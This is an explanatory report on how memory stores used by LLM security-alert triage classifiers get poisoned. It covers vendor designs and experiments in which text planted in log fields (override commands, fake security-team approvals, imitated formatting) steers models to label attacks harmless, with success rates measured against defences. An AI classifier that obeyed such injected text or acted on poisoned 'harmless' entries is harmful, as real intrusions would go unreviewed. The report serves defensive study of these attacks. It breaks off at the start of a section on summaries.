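# Memory stores that automated classifiers write to, and how they are poisoned

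## What a classifier's memory holds and why a false "harmless" entry is dangerous

An automated classifier is a program that gives each event it receives a label such as "attack" or "harmless". Spam filters are a familiar example. Companies now also use large language models as classifiers, especially in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's computers for intrusions. Detection rules check the organisation's log, a stored record of events such as logins, file transfers and program starts, and raise an alert when something matches a suspicious pattern. The classifier then gives each alert a verdict, which is the label for that one event, whether a classifier or a human reviewer assigns it.

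A classifier reaches a verdict by reading the alert, the log records around it and usually some background tables, such as which person owns which laptop. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a language model starts from a single alert, searches a live log database for evidence, and then dismisses the alert or escalates it to a human analyst. Commercial products work in much the same way. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, for example, closes the alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves the others open for an analyst. Whoever caused an event also chose part of what the classifier reads about it, including the file name, the program name, the hour and the text of a request. Any attack on the classifier's memory starts from those fields.

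### Why classifiers get a memory

Most alerts are false alarms, and the same ones recur. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes a triage system made of several cooperating models, cites empirical studies with false-positive rates near 99% and industry reports with rates of 40–45%. The two figures almost certainly measure different things, but even the lower one means a lot of wasted work. In the sample that Tsegai and colleagues used, 1,022 of 1,247 alerts were benign, and just three detection rules produced 981 of them. The busiest rule fired on successful mail logins. Such a rule is working correctly, since it matches a pattern that can be suspicious, but only local knowledge, such as knowing that a server does this every day, can show whether the alert is benign.

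Without a memory, the classifier and the analyst behind it have to work out that local knowledge again each time. Microsoft estimates that 90% of the emails people report as phishing are harmless and that an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to find this out, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations*. One reason Microsoft gives for letting its phishing agent learn from analysts' feedback is that it reduces manual verification.

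An experiment in Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives some idea of how many false alarms a memory can prevent. In a simulated company with 200 employees and about 415,000 logged events a day, a set of correlation rules raised 4,310 false alarms a day. A variant of the rules spent a 12-hour warm-up recording which rules fired on which machines and accounts during benign activity, and suppressed those combinations afterward. False alarms fell to 62 a day, while recall, the share of attacks found, fell from 69% to 60%. Most security teams would accept that loss of recall for so few false alarms, but on new attack types, which nobody had in mind when setting up the rules, recall fell by two thirds.

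### A nightly backup

In a hypothetical case, a company backs up a group of servers every night to an outside storage provider. The transfers are large enough that a detection rule raises a "large outbound transfer" alert 40 times a month (on some nights more than one server triggers it). An analyst checks each alert and finds the backup every time. If each check takes 30 minutes, which is Microsoft's upper figure for a different kind of alert, the checks take 20 hours a month. So an analyst, or the classifier itself, proposes remembering that transfers by the backup program from this server group to this storage provider between 01:00 and 03:00 are harmless.

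Suppose an intruder controls one server in the group. The intruder can give a program any name, start it at any hour, and rent space from the same storage provider. The intruder cannot produce the backup program's digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the file came from its publisher, or an approved change ticket, the record that the company's staff authorised the job. But the proposed statement requires neither, and the intruder can meet every condition it does include.

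### The parts of a memory store

A memory store is information that a classifier keeps between runs and consults in later decisions. Each item in it is an entry. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, define the memory system of a language-model agent as a tuple (S, W, R):

- S is the persistent store, a set of entries.
- W: C → S is the write function. It takes the context C, everything the model has in front of it at that moment, and turns it into an update of the store.
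- R: Q → P(E) is the retrieval function. It takes a query from Q and returns a subset of the stored entries E.

A triage classifier queries its memory with the next alert, so its verdict on an event x depends on both x and R(x), the entries retrieved for x.

Log text is part of W's input context, so it can influence what ends up in the store. Log fields also make up the query, so they influence which entries R retrieves. An intruder who names a program after the backup program is, in effect, choosing the entry that R will retrieve.

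The write rule decides whether the system stores something. It might be an analyst's click, a count of past events or the model's own judgement. Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which current agents write to memory. In a cautious design, a new entry begins as a candidate entry, which a person or system has proposed but which does not yet affect verdicts. It may then spend time in quarantine, where the system records and tests it without letting it affect verdicts. Promotion moves it into active use once it meets an evidence threshold, a required amount and kind of support. An entry's provenance is the record of where it came from and who or what approved it. According to Dash and colleagues, current agents have no robust way of tracking provenance, and they retrieve entries without verifying their origin.

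### Four forms an entry can take

The statement about the backup could enter a memory store in quite different forms, and the form greatly affects how much harm the statement does if it is false.

A "harmless" entry stored as a fixed suppression rule is a condition over log fields, and the system automatically closes every alert that matches it. In Microsoft's product, these alerts never reach the model, and the documentation tells customers to disable any tuning rule that resolves alerts they want the agent to triage. A missing signature does not prevent this, because no classifier or analyst examines the alert.

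A written lesson is a sentence or two in ordinary language that the system gives the model when a similar alert arrives. Microsoft's agent uses stored lessons as supporting evidence in its decision, so in principle the model can still weigh the missing signature against a lesson about the backup. How much weight a particular model gives the signature has to be tested, because it can't be inferred from the lesson's wording.

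The store can also keep a past case, which is an earlier alert with its evidence and verdict. The system retrieves it as an example when a new alert resembles it. The entry contains no general claim about backups and no stated limit on where its verdict applies; that depends on the similarity measure. The system may therefore use the alert that an analyst closed in March as a precedent for a transfer at 04:00 or to another provider.

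A statistical baseline of normal behaviour consists only of numbers, so a reviewer has no false sentence to find and delete. Canale's baselines learn what is normal for each person, device, service, job and container, and flag a pairing that has never occurred or a volume far from the mean. If large nightly transfers have pushed up the mean for a server, a theft of similar size may raise no alert.

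A known-good entry is an entry in any of these forms to the effect that events matching a pattern are harmless.

### Why a false "harmless" entry hides its own error

Suppose an entry in the store wrongly labels the backup program's transfers as attacks. The next night, the classifier escalates an alert, and an analyst opens it, finds the backup and complains. At 40 alerts a month, the error is unlikely to last a week. If the entry instead wrongly labels the transfers as harmless, the classifier closes the alerts and nobody does the review that would have exposed the error. Tsegai and colleagues describe the same imbalance for single verdicts, where a closed alert may receive no further review, while a needless escalation takes up analysts' time.

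False "attack" entries also cause harm. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes how analysts who face too many alerts investigate only some of them and become more likely to miss real incidents, so an attacker might benefit from causing false alarms. But analysts can at least see a flood of false alarms.

Learning theorists model this situation as "apple tasting", named for the fact that the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to eat it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) traces the model to work by Helmbold and colleagues from 2000. In each of T rounds, the learner receives an instance and predicts 0 or 1, but it sees the true label only after predicting 1. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter, which users rarely correct about mail in the spam folder because they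 rarely look there. With security alerts, a prediction of 1 means "attack" and leads to a review, while a prediction of 0 means "harmless" and leads to no review. In the formal definition in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, the learner's history receives a blank symbol instead of a label after a prediction of 0. A store that counts every unreviewed backup alert as another confirmation replaces that blank with its own guess.

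Missing feedback increases the worst-case number of mistakes by an amount that one can calculate. Assume that some rule in a known class H gets every label right. If the learner sees every label, the best deterministic method makes at most L(H) mistakes over any number of rounds, where L(H) is a fixed number called the Littlestone dimension of the class. For apple-tasting feedback, Chase and Mehalel prove an upper bound of order √(L(H)·T·log T) on the number of mistakes over T rounds. For every class they call hard, the worst-case number of mistakes grows roughly as √T.

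Even this slower growth depends on predicting 1 now and then to check. In one of Chase and Mehalel's simple cases, when a hypothesis still fits the evidence, the learner goes against it about √T times before checking it. With 480 backup alerts in a year, that would mean a check after about 22 unreviewed ones. A permanent known-good entry allows no checks, so if it is false, every malicious event it covers adds a mistake. The theorem also favors the defender by assuming that one rule stays correct throughout, so that a single check can eliminate a wrong hypothesis for good, whereas forty honest backups in January do not establish that a program with the same name is harmless in August.

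An entry can also become false without an attacker. In an interview in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, warns that companies often assume a memory is accurate because it is permanent, when it may be stale. If the company in the example changed its storage provider and forgot about the old entry, the classifier would keep treating transfers to the old provider as harmless, even though backups no longer went there.

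Classifiers already miss many attacks, but a false "harmless" entry can still make an intruder much less likely to be caught. All five approaches that Tsegai and colleagues studied missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, though most of those alerts came from scans of a web server and the figure may not apply to data theft. In Canale's experiments, a language model removed 90% of the false positives it received, but it also removed 31–44% of the attacks. If an intruder has a 40% chance of escaping notice each time and the misses are independent, five thefts in a row will all go unnoticed about 1% of the time. Misses on repeated thefts of the same kind probably are not independent, so the real figure would be higher, but a suppression rule that covers all five thefts raises it to 100%.

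### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker cannot open the store, edit an entry or change the classifier's instructions, and can only cause events that end up in the log. Dash and colleagues assume this kind of attacker for agents that read web pages, documents and email. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) do the same in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. Their attacker controls the content of an incoming message but cannot influence what the user later asks or how retrieval works. Some earlier studies gave the attacker direct access to the memory or to the agent, which Torres and colleagues consider impractical. Success rates from those studies are weak evidence of how often an attacker who can only cause events would succeed.

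Several kinds of party can be in this position. An outsider can send email or make requests to a public server. A customer of a cloud company chooses names for jobs and files that then appear in the company's logs. An insider can do the same with better information. Torres and colleagues separate internal from external adversaries by what they know, since knowing coworkers' names and current projects helps make a message more convincing. In the backup case, an insider already knows the program's name and the hour it runs, which an outsider would have to find out. An AI agent can also be in this position when another program classifies its actions. Every command the agent issues becomes a logged event, so its own output makes up much of what the classifier reads.

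### Memory poisoning, prompt injection and evasion

Memory poisoning means getting a store to hold an entry that helps the attacker when the classifier makes later decisions. It is easy to confuse with evasion and prompt injection, partly because attackers can combine them.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an evasion attack as one in which the attacker modifies the input to a system already in use so that the system misjudges it. The intruder on the backup server might split the stolen data into pieces small enough to stay under the alert's limit. This doesn't change the classifier, so the intruder has to disguise the next theft too. An intruder who exploits the backup entry after an honest analyst has written it too broadly is also evading the classifier, not poisoning its memory. The intruder still gets the data out, so a write rule has to guard against careless entries as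 well as planted ones.

Prompt injection is text placed in data that a language model reads, which the model then treats as an instruction or as authority. In the backup case, the text might be in a file name and affect the verdict on that one alert. Dash and colleagues point out that such text has to be present every time, whereas poisoning needs only one successful write. An attacker can use prompt injection to make that write. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, lists memory manipulation as a separate technique, and its entry, MITRE's *Memory*, includes direct and indirect prompt injection as ways to do it.

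Poisoning doesn't require an instruction. If an intruder runs forty harmless transfers under the backup program's name, a store that learns from repetition may still record such transfers as harmless. This limits defences against prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on memory poisoning, and the most sensitive caught 84% of the attempts that contained recognisable commands or triggers but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Delay makes detection harder still. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that an entry may take effect weeks after it is written, in a different session, so a detector that inspects one exchange at a time cannot observe both the write and its effect.

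The idea of corrupting what a security system learns is much older than language models. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against programs that generated signatures for computer worms, and defines poisoning as an attack on the training stage. When a classifier keeps writing to a memory store, attackers can try to poison it for as long as the system is in use. NIST's term "clean-label poisoning", for attacks in which the attacker does not control the labels of the poisoned samples, fits the backup case well because the intruder makes the transfers but an analyst or the classifier labels them "harmless".

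Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, but they define that goal differently. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful when the entry is in the store, and separately report how often a stored entry changes the agent's behaviour. For a triage classifier, the second rate matters at least as much, because a stored entry can't lead the classifier to close an alert unless it is retrieved.

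## How classifiers in use decide what to remember

Several companies have published enough about their triage systems to show how an entry gets into the memory store. Some systems add an entry only when an analyst asks for it, while others add every closed case automatically. The systems also differ in who has to approve an entry and how much it can affect the next verdict.

### Lessons from corrected verdicts

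Microsoft's triage agent can learn from analysts' corrections. The analyst reads the agent's verdict and reasoning, changes the verdict and types a reason. By default, this comment only goes into an audit list. To write to the agent's memory, the analyst has to select an option to teach the agent. The agent then rewrites the comment as a lesson and shows a preview, while automated checks test whether the feedback is relevant to the email and whether it conflicts with earlier feedback. Once the analyst saves the lesson, the agent uses it as supporting evidence when a similar email arrives. Each alert can receive feedback only once.

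According to the documentation as of May 2026, anyone with at least the agent's own permissions can teach it without anyone else's approval. For email, those are the permissions to manage alerts and read message content. Rejecting a lesson requires the Security Administrator role, so an analyst without that role can't remove a false "harmless" lesson they have added.

The conflict check can make this worse, because it compares new feedback with old feedback and not with the facts. If the old lesson is false, an analyst who tries to correct it gets an error message. Microsoft advises the analyst either to reword the new feedback so it no longer conflicts or to reject the old feedback, which takes an administrator. The damage is limited to email and collaboration alerts, the only ones on which the agent accepts feedback. The agent also triages some cloud and identity alerts, but analysts can't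 yet teach it about those, and they couldn't teach it a lesson about something like the nightly backup.

Microsoft's guidance on writing feedback is sensible. Most of its good examples state a condition that legitimate mail must meet, such as that messages from benefits providers must come from one named domain. Such a lesson mainly helps the agent catch phishing, although a model could wrongly infer from it that anything from the domain can be trusted. One of the bad examples is that an email is legitimate if its subject line has a positive tone. But the checks, as Microsoft describes them, don't measure how many other emails a lesson would cover, so a broad lesson could pass if it fits the email at hand.

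The corrections probably also skew towards "harmless". The agent closes supposed false alarms itself, so analysts mostly see, and can correct, alerts that it has labelled as attacks. Even if every lesson is accurate, the store is likely to fill up with known-good entries.

Still, writing to memory only when an analyst disagrees with the agent has an advantage. The agent's verdict never becomes a lesson just because nobody objected to it, and an analyst who overrules the agent has presumably thought about the case.

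### Past cases as memory

Elastic, which sells a security monitoring platform, has described the system its own security team uses. In this system, nobody chooses to write an entry. When an alert arrives, the system looks up the closed cases from the past 30 days that involve the same detection rule and passes them to a language model called the Pattern Finder. The model also receives the rule's investigation guide, which contains instructions from the engineers who wrote the rule, and details about the user. The Pattern Finder reports what percentage of recent cases were false positives or benign, whether the activity is rare or common, and how severe the alert seems. A second model runs queries and reaches a verdict, and a third writes a summary for the analyst.

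The Pattern Finder is instructed to treat an analyst's closure reason and closure notes as "the truth". It also reads earlier AI verdicts and summaries on the same rule, partly to check whether the AI is usually right about this type of case. This can work well. In one case Elastic shows, the Pattern Finder found that earlier verdicts had repeatedly overrated a rule's alerts.

According to Elastic, it is critical context if 48 of a rule's 50 alerts were false positives. In the backup example, the Pattern Finder would report after a month that all forty "large outbound transfer" cases were benign. That percentage covers the whole rule and doesn't distinguish cases by the program's signature or the destination, so a theft that triggered the same rule would be presented with the same 100% benign rate. The second model can still query the logs and notice the difference. An old mistake also stops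 counting after 30 days, unless a newer closure repeats it.

Elastic's Pattern Finder has no tools, but it can still misinterpret its input, and its report goes directly to the model that decides the verdict. Elastic's claim that the lack of tools prevents injected content from overriding the Pattern Finder's behaviour is therefore too strong.

With this extra context, the share of the AI's verdicts that were correct rose from 60% to 92%. Elastic calculates correctness by comparing the AI's verdict with the analyst's closure reason, so the figure measures agreement with analysts. Whether it also measures accuracy depends on how the analysts reach their verdicts.

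### When the analyst's label depends on the AI's verdict

An analyst's label is most useful for correcting a memory if the analyst would have given the same label without seeing the AI's. At first, Elastic's analysts probably labeled cases mostly without the AI's influence. They had stopped reading its summaries, which were wrong so often that triaging by hand was faster. After the improvements, they began to double-check the summary and close the case right away, so some of the increase in agreement may come from analysts following the AI more often.

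After these changes, Elastic added a "Close Case: AI Correct" button to the messages analysts receive in Slack, a workplace chat program that also runs on phones. One click assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes, tags the case and closes it.

Elastic doesn't describe the text that the button writes or how long analysts look at a case before clicking, so the button's effect on the labels has to be inferred. If the closure notes repeat the AI's reasoning, the Pattern Finder will later read that reasoning in a field that its instructions describe as written by an analyst and true. The dashboard will also count the case as a correct AI verdict. A wrong verdict that gets one careless click would therefore improve the measured accuracy and serve as evidence for the next 30 days. The button also makes agreeing much easier than disagreeing, which still requires the analyst to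 choose another closure reason and explain it.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose analysts accept the AI's verdict without checking in a share r of cases and judge the others correctly on their own. If the AI is right with probability a in both groups, then

agreement = r + (1 − r) · a.

If analysts check every case, 92% agreement means 92% accuracy. If they approve half of the cases without checking, the same agreement means 84% accuracy, and if they approve 80% that way, it means 60%, which is where Elastic started. There is no evidence that Elastic's analysts are nearly that careless, and the button may have come too late to affect the 92%, but the agreement figure alone can't rule it out. Elastic could settle the question by hiding the AI's verdict on a random sample of cases until the analyst has decided, but it doesn't report having tried this.

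Elastic's system closes some alerts without an analyst. According to a companion post on the pipeline, it does this when a model returns "false positive" with high confidence, and a final-review model can close a whole case on the same terms. Later triage receives the outcomes of recent cases that share details with the new alert, including whether they were marked as false positives. Elastic doesn't say whether cases that a model closed also enter the 30-day history. If they do, the Pattern Finder could be learning from verdicts that no human has reviewed.

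*Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks* (Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino) describes 17 agents that triage low-severity alerts at Databricks, a data-platform company, with one agent for each alert source. The agents had triaged over 18,000 alerts and escalated 3.2% of them, or about 580. Analysts review and label the escalated alerts, and Databricks uses the labels to tune the agents and test future changes. The labels can reveal needless escalations but not attacks among the more than 17,000 alerts that the agents didn't escalate, where labels would matter most. This is an example of the apple-tasting problem, and tuning on these labels will tend to make the agents escalate less.

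The main result has the same limitation. Shapton and colleagues found that the escalated low-severity alerts were roughly ten times more likely to be real than the alerts the company already ranked as medium or high. This is impressive, but it covers only the alerts that analysts see. The company plans to have analysts review closed alerts too, which would supply the missing labels.

### Filters that act before any model

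Much of the memory in these systems is ordinary code or queries. At Databricks, a fixed filter compares each alert's title and context with known harmless patterns, such as trusted network addresses, the usual activity of service accounts and the expected behaviour of company tools. Shapton and colleagues report that it closes between 30% and 95% of alerts, depending on the source, before any language model runs. This design is reasonable because the filter costs almost nothing to run, and the company's first attempt, which put all the alert data into a single prompt, escalated half of all alerts. But for some sources, it means that nearly all alerts are closed because they match a known harmless pattern. Shapton and colleagues don't describe who approves new patterns or whether old ones expire.

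Elastic runs similar checks, with up to 16 queries for an alert that contains a network address. One of them closes the alert if the company's login service recorded a low-risk sign-on from the same address within the past 24 hours. Engineers wrote the rule, but the addresses that satisfy it change every day with the log, so it is part fixed rule and part learned baseline. Elastic's published query matches the address but not the user. For detection rules that use this check, an employee's login that morning might therefore close alerts caused by an intruder working through the employee's laptop.

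*WARDEN* (Zane, 2026), a master's thesis, describes a triage system for a company that monitors its customers' networks. The system keeps a knowledge base of false positives that analysts have reviewed. An analyst saves each one with stable details such as a file path, process name or source address. If a new alert strongly matches an entry, a filter in the code closes the alert. If the match is weaker, a language model compares the alert with the stored pattern and decides whether to close it or send it on for a full investigation.

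The filter settled nine of 60 real alerts (15%) in an average of 0.1 seconds, compared with an average of 233 seconds across all 60. Zane also reports that analysts were satisfied with 90% of the results. They gave this feedback on a dashboard that displays the system's verdict and reasoning, so the figure has the same weakness as the agreement figure at Elastic. Zane lists the knowledge base's limited awareness of context as one limitation.

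The model's check on weaker matches is designed to catch honest mistakes, such as an exclusion that an analyst defined imprecisely. It may miss an intruder who imitates a known program. If the intruder copies the backup program's file path and process name exactly, the alert could count as a strong match and no model would examine it, while a genuine backup whose path changed slightly after an update would be checked. This risk depends on which fields an entry contains, because a source address inside the company's network is harder to copy than a name.

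### What security teams store

The best data on what such memories contain come from the related field of code scanning. Semgrep and Datadog sell scanners that search a company's source code for vulnerabilities without running it. Here too, the scanners produce many false alarms, and a language model uses a memory to sort them. The person who wrote the code corresponds to the person who caused the logged event.

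Semgrep's *Inside the AI Memories Security Teams Are Writing* (2026) analyses thousands of memories, which are short instructions in ordinary language. The table's third column is an interpretation of what must be true for each kind of memory to be safe.

| Why the team considers the finding harmless | Share of memories | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The code never runs in production | 25.6% | Where the code is or what it is for |
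| The software framework already provides protection | 21.9% | A safeguard elsewhere |
| The data come from a trusted service | 10.4% | The source of the data |
| It is mock or sample data | 8.5% | Where the code is or what it is for |
| Something else validates the input | 8.2% | A safeguard elsewhere |
| Only internal users or administrators can reach it | 6.9% | Where the code is or what it is for |
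| It is a test file | 5.5% | Where the code is or what it is for |
| The code is archived | 4.4% | Where the code is or what it is for |
| The output is encoded safely | 2.9% | A safeguard elsewhere |
| The database query is built safely | 2.7% | A safeguard elsewhere |

The listed shares add up to 97%, and every category is a reason to ignore a finding, so almost all of the entries in this memory are known-good entries. These are the most dangerous kind, but it's no surprise that they are also the most common, because teams write memories to get rid of false alarms.

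Fifty-one percent of the memories rely on where the code is or what it is for. One of Semgrep's examples covers every finding in a directory of certificates that the team uses only for local development. Anyone who can add a file to that directory can meet the condition.

Another 36% of memories rely on a safeguard elsewhere, and these can become false when the code changes. In one of Semgrep's examples, all routes in an application pass through a component that checks the user's login, so any finding about missing authentication is a false positive. If a developer later adds a route that bypasses the component, the scanner will report missing authentication, and the memory will cause this correct report to be labeled a false positive. These percentages are shares of memories, and Semgrep doesn't report how many findings each memory suppresses or how many memories are still true.

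A security engineer can write a memory directly to Semgrep's store, or the system may suggest one based on a developer's explanation for dismissing a finding. An administrator must approve a suggested memory before it takes effect. Microsoft's lessons don't get this review by a second person, but the quality of the review depends on how well the administrator knows the code.

Datadog's design relies more on the model's judgement. Maring explains in *Reduce SAST false positives with agentic evaluation and Bits Memories* that the system draws on the organisation's past false-positive reports for a detection rule and on free-text notes from its teams. New reports and notes affect the next evaluations, and Maring mentions no approval step. But he describes memories as "evidence, not a suppression list". The model also reads the surrounding code, and if the new finding differs from the earlier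 pattern, the model should rely on the current evidence.

Each memory applies to one rule but to every repository in the organisation, which could cause errors when teams follow different conventions. In Maring's example, one team might treat a web address as safe once it has passed a check against a central list of permitted addresses, while another might require a check closer to where the program uses it. If the first team records its convention, the memory will also be available when the model evaluates the second team's code. The model then has to detect that the convention doesn't apply there, and Maring doesn't report how often it does.

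### How often verdicts are wrong without an attack on the memory

All of these stores can also record ordinary mistakes. Canale's experiments with language models in a simulated company include a test in which nobody had planted misleading text in the log. Of its 114 alerts, 65 came from real attacks. For 59 of these, the model received evidence that included an event from an attack that counted toward the score. Without a fixed policy, the smaller of two Gemini models closed 31 of the 59, and the larger one, Gemini 4, closed 21.

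The share of "harmless" verdicts that are false is what matters for a memory, and it can be calculated from the precision and false-positive rates that Canale reports. The smaller model closed 81 alerts as harmless, including 36 attack alerts. Gemini 4 closed 71, including 27 attack alerts. If a system had stored each closure as a past case, 44% of the smaller model's "harmless" cases and 38% of Gemini 4's would have been false.

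Those shares would be much lower in an ordinary queue, because more than half of the alerts in this test were real attacks. The smaller model closed 55% of the attack alerts and 92% of the false alarms. If it kept those rates in a queue of 18,000 alerts with 1% attacks, it would store about 100 attacks wrongly labelled harmless, along with more than 16,000 correct cases. The wrong cases would be only 0.6% of the total, but they would describe the kinds of attack that the model already mistakes for normal activity, and later attacks of the same kind would be the alerts most likely to retrieve them.

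Asking the same model again is a poor way to find these errors. When Canale repeated a run of the triage stage with randomness set to zero, all 169 verdicts were unchanged. A store that counts repeated verdicts from one model as separate confirmations could count a single error many times.

Canale's full pipeline sends the riskiest alerts directly to analysts and lets the model close the others only when it states high confidence. Over three simulated worlds, the pipeline detected 127 attacks, only 25 of which depended on the model's verdict. Canale found that Gemini 4 lost none of those 25, though it lost four attacks in three new worlds. Even in the first three worlds, it closed 109 alerts that contained attack events. No attack was lost there, because each had raised at least one other alert that stayed open. A security team could reasonably be happy with that result, but a memory that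 learned from closed alerts would have recorded those 109 as harmless.

Whether such errors reach the store depends on the write rule. In Microsoft's design, a wrong closure remains a single mistake unless someone turns it into feedback. In Elastic's design, an analyst who accepts a wrong verdict with one click adds it to the cases the Pattern Finder consults.

Other tests give much lower error rates. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave language models 135 network alerts, each with a recording of the traffic around it. The best model, GPT-5, was right on 98% of the alerts from one public dataset and 97.1% of those from another. It recognised all 80 false alarms and missed 3 of the 55 attacks, so 3 of its 83 "harmless" verdicts (3.6%) were wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, was right on 75% and 51.4% of the alerts, respectively. It mostly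 erred by mistaking false alarms for attacks, but it also missed 8 attacks, so 15% of its "harmless" verdicts were wrong.

The two studies differ in how much of the evidence the model gets in one place. The datasets Jajodia and colleagues used include password guessing, port scans and attempts to overload a server, which tend to leave repetitive traces in network traffic. Canale spread the traces of many attacks over the logs of several systems and added harmless activity that resembled them. In another part of Jajodia and colleagues' benchmark, models had to answer a series of questions about a whole incident, and the best one fully solved only 8 of 25 scenarios. The error rate in a real company's queue is therefore likely to depend heavily on the type of alert, and a write rule that is safe for port scans may be far too permissive for data theft.

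## How text in a log changes a verdict

Language models misjudge some alerts even when nobody is trying to mislead them. An attacker can raise the error rate by writing text into the log for the model to read.

In most prompt injection, the attacker first has to get the text in front of the model, for example by putting it on a web page and hoping that someone's assistant opens the page. Logs remove this step because security teams record suspicious requests on purpose. A request that tries to break into a database is logged along with any other text the attacker put in it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that a single request can carry both the attack and the text that excuses it. The defender can't simply stop recording such text, because it is also evidence of the attack.

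### Fields an outsider can fill

An outsider can write text into several parts of a log with a single web request. The log often keeps the address requested, the body of the request and the user agent, a line that names the browser or other program and that the sender can set to anything. Pandey and Bhujang also include attempted usernames and the domain names that a computer looks up. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) note in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that users of cloud services choose the names of stored files and the parameters of their requests, and that the provider records these word for word. They distinguish such fields from those the provider fills in itself, such as the credential behind a request, which an intruder can steal but can't replace with a sentence of their own.

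Error messages are especially useful to an attacker, because developers want them to include whatever caused the error. If someone tries to follow a user who doesn't exist, a social network may log the name they typed. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, describes a tool that sends malformed requests to an application without knowing what the application logs. On a test social network, 120 requests left the tool's text in 29 records.

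The text doesn't always reach the log intact. In a hotel-booking application, the tool could only insert text into the requested web address, and URL encoding garbled it. The attack still worked there in 82% of trials. Which fields reach the log depends on the company's systems. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* lists the fields that reach one production log system.

Researchers have also shown this on commercial products. In December 2024, the security company Tenable told Google that Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarises logs for cloud customers, followed instructions in a user-agent field. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), Google fixed this by no longer displaying links in the summaries. That blocks phishing links but doesn't prevent the text from changing how the summary describes the event. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’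 attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that in August 2026, researchers at the startup Tenet used planted error logs to steer agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry.

There is less evidence from real attackers. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes phishing emails that hide long harmless passages, in one case a whole romance novel, in type too small for people to see. The attackers apparently want an AI filter to judge the email harmless. The email security company Sublime Security saw a few dozen such cases in one week but didn't see the trick work.

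### Four classes of text and four defences

Pandey and Bhujang gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, synthetic log entries and asked it to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Each condition had 200 entries. Of these, 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing and attempts to slip commands into a database, and 80 were harmless. The researchers added text to one outsider-controlled field in each of the 120 attack entries. The text belonged to one of four classes:

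- A direct command tells the model to disregard its instructions and call the entry harmless.
- A false claim of authority poses as a note from the security team, which has supposedly approved the activity.
- Imitated formatting copies the marks that close a log entry, or the layout of a finished analysis, so that a verdict seems to come from outside the log.
- Disguised text puts a command behind a prefix that makes it look like encoded data.

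They tried each class with four setups. The plain prompt strings the fields together without any warning. The tagged prompt marks where each field begins and ends, and states that the contents are untrusted data. The other two setups add to the tagged prompt either a filter that removes suspicious phrases before the model reads the entry, or a constraint that forces the model's output into a fixed form, such as one of a few labels or one of three prepared recommendations.

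The table gives the share of the 120 attacks on which the text succeeded. Success means a "harmless" label, a summary that omits or plays down the attack, or a recommendation to do nothing. Disguised text failed in all 12 of its conditions, so it isn't in the table.

| Task | Injected text | Plain prompt | Tagged prompt | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Direct command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
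| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated formatting | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Direct command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | Direct command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Imitated formatting | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

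Direct commands, the best-known kind of prompt injection, didn't get any attacks labelled harmless. Pandey and Bhujang suspect that developers have trained models specifically to resist such commands. The false claims of authority worked far better, perhaps because they give the model a reason to discount evidence it has read correctly.

The experiment has no control without injected text, so it can't directly show whether gpt-4o-mini would have mislabelled many of these attacks anyway. The direct commands provide some evidence that it would not have, since the model recognised all 120 attacks in that condition, although the command itself may have made the entries look more suspicious. This result also suggests that these attacks were easy to recognise. Canale's language models closed many attack alerts without any injected text, and a false note from the security team might change the verdict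 much more easily in cases as ambiguous as those.

Averaged over all classes and tasks, the success rate falls from 26.6% with the plain prompt to 11.8% with fixed output. This average makes the defences look stronger than they are, because it includes classes that an attacker would learn not to use. For labels, the most successful class reaches 68% with the plain prompt and 17% with tags. It reaches 22% with the filter and 33% with fixed output, so by this measure neither addition improved on the tagged prompt.

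### Why fixed labels did not solve the problem

The 33% seems odd at first, because the fixed-output setup includes the tagged prompt, which limited false authority to 15%. With 120 attacks per condition, the gap between 15% and 33% is unlikely to be chance, but the gap between 15% and 22% could be.

Restricting the output to fixed labels prevents the model from repeating an attacker's sentence, but the model has already read the injected text and can still choose "harmless", the label the attacker wants. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice also tips doubtful cases towards "harmless". This is plausible but probably incomplete. They describe the choice as binary in one place and list three labels, including "suspicious", in another. Cases in which the model merely downgraded an attack also stayed below 8% in every labelling condition. Even if every downgrade under the tagged prompt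 had become a "harmless" label, the rate of "harmless" labels would have risen only to about 23%.

Fixed labels are still useful in a memory store. If the system saves only the label, the attacker can't add their own wording to the store. An entry can be false, but it can't contain a general claim the attacker wrote.

### Summaries as stored records

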